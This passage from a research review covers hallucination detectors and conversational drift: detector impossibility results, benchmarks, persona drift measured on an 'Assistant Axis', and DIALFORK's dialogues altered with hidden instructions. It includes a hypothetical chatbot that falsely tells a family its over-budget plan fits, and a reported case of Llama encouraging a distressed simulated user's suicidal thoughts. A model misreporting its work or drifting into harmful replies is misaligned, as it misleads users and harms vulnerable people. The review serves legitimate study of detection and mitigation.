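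Now suppose we show the detector "1 is on the list" over and over. The list might stop at 1, so a successful detector must eventually return "hallucinates". As soon as it does, we show it "2 is on the list" until it returns "hallucinates" again, then move on to 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number is on the list and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has wrongly returned "hallucinates" infinitely often. If the detector instead never returns "hallucinates" while we repeat some number, it fails for the list that ends there.

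The second version of the problem removes this difficulty by showing the detector every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector returns "hallucinates" as soon as it finds a false statement that the model can produce, and otherwise returns "does not hallucinate". If the list stops at 7, the detector will see "8 is on the list" labelled false, and it will return "hallucinates" if the model can produce that statement. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection of candidate worlds, and they take this as support for training with expert feedback.

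The theorem has limited practical implications because the detector in its proof only looks up statements whose labels it has already seen, and a useful detector has to judge new ones. The proof also assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels are needed and whether detection would still work if some were wrong.

The impossibility result also has limits. It applies to judging a whole model that writes without prompts, not to scoring one answer. It counts a detector as successful only if it stops making mistakes altogether, so it does not rule out one that is right 80% of the time. It also represents the model only as a set of possible statements, without the probabilities or hidden states that many detectors use. The theorem is therefore consistent with semantic entropy working moderately well without labels.

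### Conditions for a credible test

The weaknesses of these studies suggest what a test needs before its scores can guide a choice of detector:

- The model under test writes the answers, and any probe reads that model's hidden states. A test of detectors for other models' text should be labelled as such.
- People check the labels on a random sample of the same answers, and the researchers report how often the labels are wrong.
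- Abstentions form a separate group, so a detector gets no credit for recognizing "I don't know".
- The comparison includes answer length and a classifier trained on the text alone, with the same training examples as the probes but without the reference answers.
- Some test questions come from subjects and datasets that the detector did not train on. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored only 0.52 on RAGTruth.
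- The test set is large enough for the differences claimed. With 100 answers, half of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.91 has a margin of error of about 0.06. Reducing this to 0.02 takes roughly 850 answers.
- The results include the share of correct flags at a realistic rate of hallucination, and the cost of each check.

None of the three comparisons meets all of these conditions. *The Illusion of Progress* has a length baseline and a judge that people checked, but it counts refusals as errors. PARALLAX has a text baseline but relies on answers that other models wrote. OpenHalDet avoids both problems, but its 16 detectors include neither answer length nor a classifier trained on text alone, so its best probes could still be partly detecting style.

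## How drift over a conversation differs from hallucination

Drift is the gradual departure of a whole conversation or task from its goal, its instructions or the character assigned to the model. A conversation can drift even if every sentence in it is true, so a detector that checks individual sentences can miss it. Drift and hallucination are easy to tell apart in a simple example but harder to tell apart in the research literature, where some papers classify departures from a procedure as hallucination and others classify false memories as drift.

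### A trip that loses its purpose

Suppose a family of four asks a chatbot to plan a three-night trip to the town where the children's grandmother lives. They have $2,000 for transport, lodging and outings, and they want to spend most of the time with her. Over ten turns, each a message and a reply, they ask small questions, such as whether there is anywhere with a pool. The model answers each question correctly and adds its suggestion to the plan.

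| Turn | Change to the plan | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train tickets | $320 | $320 |
| 2 | Three nights at a guesthouse near the grandmother | $450 | $770 |
| 3 | A resort with a pool, 40 km away, instead of the guesthouse | $600 | $1,370 |
| 4 | A rental car | $280 | $1,650 |
| 5 | Friday at a theme park | $360 | $2,010 |
| 6 | Saturday at a water park | $240 | $2,250 |
| 7 | A dinner show on Saturday | $260 | $2,510 |
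| 8 | A fourth night at the resort | $350 | $2,860 |
| 9 | A boat tour on Sunday | $180 | $3,040 |
| 10 | Lunch with the grandmother on the way home | $60 | $3,100 |

All the prices, distances and opening hours are correct. But the plan now costs 55% more than the family wanted to spend, and it sets aside only one lunch for the grandmother. The family never increased its budget, and none of the model's replies included a total cost.

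It is hard to say which turn was the mistake. The total passes $2,000 at turn 5, but adding the theme park was no more of a mistake than choosing the resort. With the guesthouse and no car, the same day at the theme park would have brought the total to only $1,130. The loss of time with the grandmother doesn't even pass a clear limit at any one turn.

### What the detectors would report

CHAIR and POPE don't apply because the conversation contains no image. A claim-by-claim check against the web would find support for every price and opening hour, so the conversation would get a perfect score.

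The result changes if the checker uses the family's opening request as its only source. The request mentions neither the resort nor the theme park, so the checker would mark both as unsupported. But it would also mark the train tickets and the guesthouse, which suited the family, so its flags would show only that the model had added information, as the family had asked it to.

Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of whether they fit the budget. If the model suggests the theme park in all ten samples for turn 5, the semantic entropy is zero. If it suggests the theme park five times, a zoo three times and a boat trip twice, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, although all three may be good ideas.

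A probe trained on right and wrong answers should give every reply a low score, since every reply is right. This limitation comes from the training labels, so a probe trained on other labels might do better. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes linear probes for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent performing tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld. The probes predicted three steps in advance whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989. An agent can fail for reasons other than losing track of its goal, so this result shows that failure is predictable in that environment but does not establish that the probes detect drift.

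A program that adds up the prices would check the budget better than any of these detectors, and it would raise an alarm at turn 5. Time with the grandmother is harder to add up, so a person or a model judge would probably have to compare the current plan with the opening request.

### A false claim about the conversation

Suppose the model ends its tenth reply with "This is within your budget." This sentence is a hallucination because the plan costs $3,100 and the budget is $2,000. The reference is the record of the conversation, which serves as W in Liu and colleagues' definition.

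A web search would not expose the error, since no website lists this family's budget. A checker that compares the sentence with the conversation could find the error only by adding up the costs from all ten turns. Comparing the sentence with one earlier message at a time would fail, as it did for the company that missed its revenue forecast. The same sentence would have been true at turn 4, when the total was $1,650, and wrong by $10 at turn 5.

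Deleting the sentence removes the hallucination but leaves the family with the same unsuitable plan. Replacing it with "This comes to $3,100, which is $1,100 over your budget" also removes the hallucination and lets the family decide whether to cut the plan or spend more. Conversely, if the model had invented a free breakfast at the guesthouse in turn 2, it would have hallucinated while the plan was still what the family wanted.

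*HaluMem* (2025) tests whether systems that store memories of past conversations make false claims about what was said in them. It separates errors in extracting a memory, in updating it and in using it to answer a question. A false statement about the budget could come from any of these stages. For example, the system might never have stored the $2,000 figure, or it might have stored it correctly and then fabricated an answer. The benchmark has about 15,000 memory points and more than 3,400 questions, with an average of over a thousand conversation turns per simulated user.

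### A score that cannot fall

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a paper at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on multi-turn interactions, draws the same contrast between hallucination and drift. It defines *intent drift* as a conversation's gradual divergence from what the user intended, even when the individual steps appear correct. It proposes measuring this with the Intent Drift Score, which combines semantic, structural and temporal signals. Computing the score takes time proportional to the length of the conversation, so it could be used on very long ones.

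The conference's public pages give only the abstract, which contains no formula and few details of the experiments. It reports that the score correlates above 0.82 with human ratings and identifies drift earlier than BLEU, ROUGE or "graph-based diagnostics". It doesn't specify the type of correlation, the number of dialogues or the question the raters answered.

BLEU and ROUGE are weak baselines for detecting drift. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE both score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. A suggestion to visit a theme park would score low against the family's opening request whether or not the family could afford it. A more demanding comparison would use a model judge to check after every turn whether the plan still fits the request.

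The correlation also needs a control for conversation length. The score is *prefix-monotone*, which presumably means it never decreases as the conversation gets longer. If people also tend to see more drift in longer conversations, any quantity that grows with length will correlate with their ratings. The abstract doesn't compare the score with the number of turns, which is one such quantity.

A score that never decreases also cannot show recovery. Suppose that at turn 11 the family points out the cost, and the model goes back to the guesthouse and drops the car and the outings. The plan now costs $770 and leaves the whole trip for the grandmother, but the score must be at least as high as it was at turn 10. The score might stop rising, but that could also happen if the plan stayed $1,100 over budget. Such a score can be useful as an alarm or as a record of the worst point reached, but a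 developer would need a second measure that can go down to tell whether the conversation has recovered.

### Does drift keep growing?

It is natural to expect a model to depart further from its goal with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this by comparing models with a reference model that stands in for behaviour consistent with the goal. After each turn, both models process the conversation so far, and the divergence between them is

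D_t = Σ q_t(y) × ln(q_t(y) ÷ p_t(y))

where q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible output y at turn t, p_t(y) is the reference model's probability, and the sum runs over all outputs. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to predictions instead of attention. Suppose the next word can only be "resort" or "guesthouse". If the tested model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, D_t is 0.83.

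The reference model was GPT-4.1, with the original goal in its prompt. The tested models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 billion. They had two tasks:

- In a rewriting task of eight turns, a model had to restate a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Each new turn added a conflicting request, such as a personal anecdote.
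- In τ-bench, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and talked to an agent for a shop or an airline.

Each task had a version in which the researchers restated the goal at two points. On τ-bench, these were turns 4 and 7. Another model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well the customer's messages fitted the assigned goal and profile. The table gives the τ-bench averages over all turns:

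| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Without reminders, the divergence varied fairly little from early to late turns. Reminders lowered it by 6% to 12% and improved the ratings. The paper also claims reductions of up to 30%, which fit a second set of figures, such as a fall from 0.42 to 0.29 for the smaller Llama model. It doesn't explain why the divergence for that model is below 1 in one place and above 5 in another.

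Dongre and colleagues interpret the results as an equilibrium, in which some force pulls the divergence back whenever it gets too high. To test this, they fitted the line

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t

in which a negative b means that high values tend to precede falls. The expected change is zero when D_t equals −a/b, so this is their estimate of the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders. For the 70B model, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper reports a consistent downward shift.

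The negative slopes are weak evidence of a pull towards equilibrium. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a mean of 15, it would fall by 5 on average after a value of 20 and rise by 5 on average after a value of 10. The slope would then be −1 without any pull, and four of the six published slopes are between −0.95 and −1.25. Another is −2.44, which would mean that each deviation leads to one about 1.4 times as large in the opposite direction, so the divergence would never settle. The published rank correlations suggest that each line was fitted to only seven points, the changes between eight turns.

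The study gives some evidence against steady growth, at least in short conversations with older models. But a conversation can move away from its goal while the divergence stays constant. Both models continue the same history, so if GPT-4.1 would also suggest a theme park to a family already staying at a resort, the divergence at turn 5 is small. The cost of the trip could rise at every turn without the divergence changing. D_t measures how differently two models would continue a conversation, not how far the plan has moved since the first turn, which is what the family cares about.

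*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, and four model judges rated the student's symptoms after every four messages. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Giving these prompts only when the ratings had shifted worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule.

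The best method reduced drift by 87%. It used a second model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write an instruction about the behaviours that had changed. Part of the reduction is probably due to the instruction targeting the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift. Still, it seems plausible that specific feedback helps more than a general reminder. In the trip example, "The plan has reached $1,650 and includes no time with the grandmother" would probably help more than "Remember the family's goals".

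### Drifting out of character

Developers train chat models to play the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured departures from this character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the hidden states for each role, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's default behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

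Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, then played users who wanted help with coding, writing or emotional problems, or who wanted to discuss the nature of AI. For each of the four subjects, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing. All three tested models moved away from it in the conversations about emotional problems and about AI, whichever model played the user.

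Drift seems to be caused more by the content of the user's messages than by the length of the conversation. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. If drift simply accumulated, the earlier position should matter more. A conversation may appear to drift steadily because the user's messages gradually become more personal or philosophical.

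The researchers also gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant end but "demon" led to more harmful replies. Because the researchers assigned the roles directly, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary drift leads to harm.

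To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ on the axis and adjusted any hidden state h that fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the current position h·v is 2, the rule adds 3v and moves the position to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged. Applied at several layers, this reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. It also helped in a conversation where Llama had gradually begun to encourage a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

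A model can drift out of character without making a false claim, but the two sometimes happen together. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. This is fiction if the user understood the request as role play, and a hallucination otherwise. A model can also make mistakes while staying in character. Lu and colleagues found that practical, limited requests keep a model in its usual character, so the trip planner could overspend by $1,100 without any unusual movement along the axis.

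### Do longer conversations cause more hallucinations?

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim to show that long conversations make models hallucinate more. If so, drift and hallucination would often occur together. They asked six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, then repeated each question 15 times, adding another snippet of text to the prompt each time. In one series the snippets were relevant but contained some subtle errors, and in the other they were irrelevant or misleading.

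With irrelevant snippets, the measured hallucination rate reached 100% for all six models by the fifth round. With relevant snippets, the rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose from 78% after the first snippet to about 90% after the last. For Llama 3 8B, the rate is 90% for both rounds in the results table, but the text has it rising to 94%.

The rates were high from the start partly because the detector is very strict. It flags an answer that has low similarity to the reference answer, contains a name or number missing from the references, or fails an entailment check against them. A correct answer therefore counts as a hallucination if it adds a correct date that the references don't include.

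The detector may also have scored more than the models' answers. From the ninth round on, the average similarity to the reference answers was 0.8228 with relevant snippets and 0.8119 with irrelevant ones for at least five of the six models. Different models are unlikely to write answers whose averages match to four decimal places. The averages may match because the scored text included the snippets, which were the same for every model. In that case, some of the rise in hallucination would come from the snippets.

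Wei and colleagues also report that hallucinations become resistant to correction once the model's attention "locks". They say this happens when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights with and without the snippets levels off at about 0.69. But this divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, so it levels off because it has nearly reached its maximum. It was already about 0.67 after the first snippet, probably because the method compares a short prompt with a much longer one and fills the shorter prompt's missing positions with near-zero weights. The paper does not describe any attempt to correct the models.

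Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*When Users Change Their Minds*, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of content much better. They turned tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and other areas into dialogues in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Performance averaged 0.778 when the model got the final requirements in one message and 0.469 when it had to work them out from the changing dialogue. In a control of the same length, the user gave the final requirements at the start and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed. Performance there averaged 0.734, so additional turns alone accounted for only about 0.04 of the 0.31 drop.

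These scores measure how well the model completed the task, so they don't show whether hallucination increased. Citations connect drift and hallucination more directly. In *Citation Drift*, Ram (2025) tracked references to 36 real papers through 240 conversations with four Llama models. Some references changed, some disappeared, and the models invented others. The worst model fabricated up to 85.6% of its citations. If a model gives the right year for a paper in turn 2 and the wrong one in turn 9, the second citation is a hallucination that readers can check without seeing turn 2, but they have to compare the two turns to see that the reference drifted.

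### Procedures, actions and memories

*Procedural hallucination* makes drift even harder to distinguish from hallucination. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) use this term in *DIALFORK* for conversations in which each of an agent's statements is fluent and plausible, but the agent departs from the procedure it should follow. It might skip or repeat a step, follow the procedure for a different task, or pursue another goal. Burdisso and colleagues state that none of the agent's statements need be false.

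To study such failures, Burdisso and colleagues had a language model play both a service agent and a customer in 24 tasks, such as arranging to view an apartment. They then replayed each of 2,134 normal dialogues with a hidden instruction that changed the agent's behaviour from a chosen turn on. Four types of change at four different turns gave 16 altered versions of every dialogue, for a total of 36,278 dialogues including the originals. Human raters, who didn't know how the dialogues had been made, gave the normal ones 94 out of 100 for following the procedure. Dialogues with the three types of change that broke the procedure most clearly scored 14 when the change came at the start and 58 when it came late.

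The altered dialogues cover almost the same subjects as the originals, so comparing their overall content works poorly. Representing each dialogue as a single vector and ranking the altered versions by distance from the original gave an agreement of 0.52 to 0.75 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers' FlowScore, which matches each turn with the most similar turn in the other dialogue, reached 0.81 to 0.85. It currently ignores the order of the turns, which is surprising for a measure of procedure.

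Knowing the procedure helped locate drift more than seeing the whole conversation did. A simple detector learned from normal dialogues which kinds of step usually follow each other, then flagged the first improbable step in a new dialogue as it unfolded. Its estimate of where the drift began was off by about two turns on average, and it flagged 93% to 95% of the altered dialogues and 12% to 16% of the normal ones. Language models that saw a complete dialogue but not the procedure were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns and flagged 72% to 83% of the altered dialogues. When the models were given the procedure, the best of them was off by 1.8 turns.

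Only some procedural hallucinations count as hallucinations under this reference's definitions. In a simplified example from Burdisso and colleagues, the agent announces that a viewing is booked before the customer has chosen an apartment, which is a false claim if no booking exists. In another, the agent suggests shared housing to a customer who asked for something else. This claims nothing false and is better described as a failure to follow instructions. Most of these failures also start abruptly at a particular turn, unlike the drift in the trip example. And a trip planner could complete every prescribed step, from transport to lodging to outings, and still exceed the budget.

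*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) extends "hallucination" to agents' actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, to the agent's past actions, or to its observations of the environment. The click on the missing Submit button belongs to the last group. The first group overlaps with drift, but the benchmark freezes a task at one decision and has a model judge the next action. If the trip planner could make bookings, such a test could catch the theme park at turn 5, because the tickets would take the total over the limit. It would be less useful for the rental car at turn 4, which was affordable and moved the trip only slightly further from its purpose.

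The term "drift" is also used for errors of memory. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, divide such errors into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They tested a memory system on 500 questions about earlier conversations, and it answered 24.9% correctly. Confabulations occurred even when the right answer was in the text supplied to the model, so better retrieval would not have prevented them. Omissions were responses indicating that the answer had not been found, so they are abstentions. Despite its name, the taxonomy classifies individual answers and doesn't measure gradual change from turn to turn.

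*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "drift" for answers that give an outdated value as the current one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly although it had all the relevant evidence, and model judges attributed 16 of these errors to drift. Human annotators tended to use this label less often. Suppose the family raised its budget to $2,500 at turn 6, and the model later said the budget was $2,000. That figure was once correct, but the statement contradicts the current record, so it is a hallucination even if researchers call it drift.

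### What each verdict requires

| | Hallucination | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A claim, or an action that presupposes one | The course of a conversation or task |
| Reference | A source, an image, the world, an environment or the conversation's record | The goal, instructions or assigned character, including any later changes |
| Is one turn enough? | Yes, given the reference | Usually not, although one turn can break a fixed limit |
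| In the trip example | "This is within your budget" | A $3,100 plan with one lunch for the grandmother |

A single turn can be judged a hallucination even if the evidence comes from many turns. For example, "This is within your budget" is one claim, although checking it means adding up ten costs. Identifying drift requires comparing stages of the conversation. In a travel plan, a final lunch with the user's grandmother would be a pleasant end to a trip that included two days with her, but it could be a sign of drift if those two days had been dropped from the plan.

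The reference for drift can also change, because users are allowed to change their minds. If the family had decided at turn 6 that it would rather have a resort holiday for $3,500, the final plan would be good, and a model that kept trying to save the visit to the grandmother would be at fault. Zhang and colleagues call this intent drift too, although here the model keeps pursuing a goal the user has given up rather than abandoning one the user still has.

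A written list of current requirements should help with both. Zhang and colleagues had a model update such a list before answering, removing whatever the user had withdrawn and any conclusions based on it. This raised the average score on their test set from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfectly accurate list, the score was 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single clear request. Losing track of the requirements therefore explains only part of the failure. The old messages apparently still interfere even when the model has the right list.
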